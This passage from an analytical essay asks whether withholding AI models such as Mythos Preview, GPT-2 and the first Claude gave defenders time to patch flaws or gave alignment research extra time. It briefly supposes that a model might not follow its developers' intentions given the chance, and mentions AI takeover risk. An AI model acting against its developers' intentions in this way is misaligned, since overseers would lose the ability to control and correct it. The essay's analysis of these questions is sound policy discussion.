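Project Glasswing is also unlikely to have supplied attackers with many targets. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck considers this a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the worst flaws in time. The data are consistent with both explanations.

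The flaws found in PHP, which runs an estimated 70% of websites, show how incomplete the search was. Security researchers found them with OpenAI and Google models more than six months after Project Glasswing began. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October. By 26 October, attackers had exploited the flaws on a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

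A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden new level of risk. At the end of October he still largely believed this but admitted he was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

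The events of the autumn only partly test his claim. Attacks increased after capable open-weight models became available, and there was no general collapse. But by then defenders had received almost five months' warning and had repaired thousands of flaws, including some of the most serious in widely used software. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work, so the damage could have been worse than in the autumn, though nobody can say by how much.

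### Did any of the time go to alignment research?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. None of the cases provides good public evidence that withholding a capability gave this research extra time.

A programmer can identify a software flaw, check that a patch removes it, and send the patch to every user, but alignment researchers have no agreed test that shows a model will behave well in new situations. A method that works on one model may also fail on a more capable successor. Toner excludes the risk of AI takeover from her argument for similar reasons. She writes that societies have often adapted to dangerous tools in the hands of bad people but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

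Keeping Mythos Preview away from criminals reduces the harm they can do with it, but doesn't affect how the model behaves when Anthropic and its partners use it. The safeguards Anthropic built before releasing Fable 5 mainly limit what users can get from the model. They don't show that the model would follow its developers' intentions if it had a chance to do otherwise.

The first Claude comes closest to an example of withholding that made time for safety research. Anthropic used the model for that research for months before selling access, but it could have continued the same work after a release, and it has not shown which results depended on the delay. If holding Claude back also slowed competitors, alignment researchers everywhere may have gained some time, but nobody has measured that effect. GPT-2's delay led to useful studies of bias, persuasion and detection, but these mostly concern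 the text the model generates and the people who read it.

Some alignment research requires a model's weights, so withholding them can leave fewer people able to do it. Meta's researchers made a similar complaint about GPT-3. A developer can give selected outsiders access, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but OpenAI's four partnerships required long negotiations and excluded everyone else.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept building stronger models while they held back existing ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and Cottier estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 before it released the last version of GPT-2. By contrast, the flu researchers who paused their experiments in 2012 stopped creating new dangers while others debated the rules.
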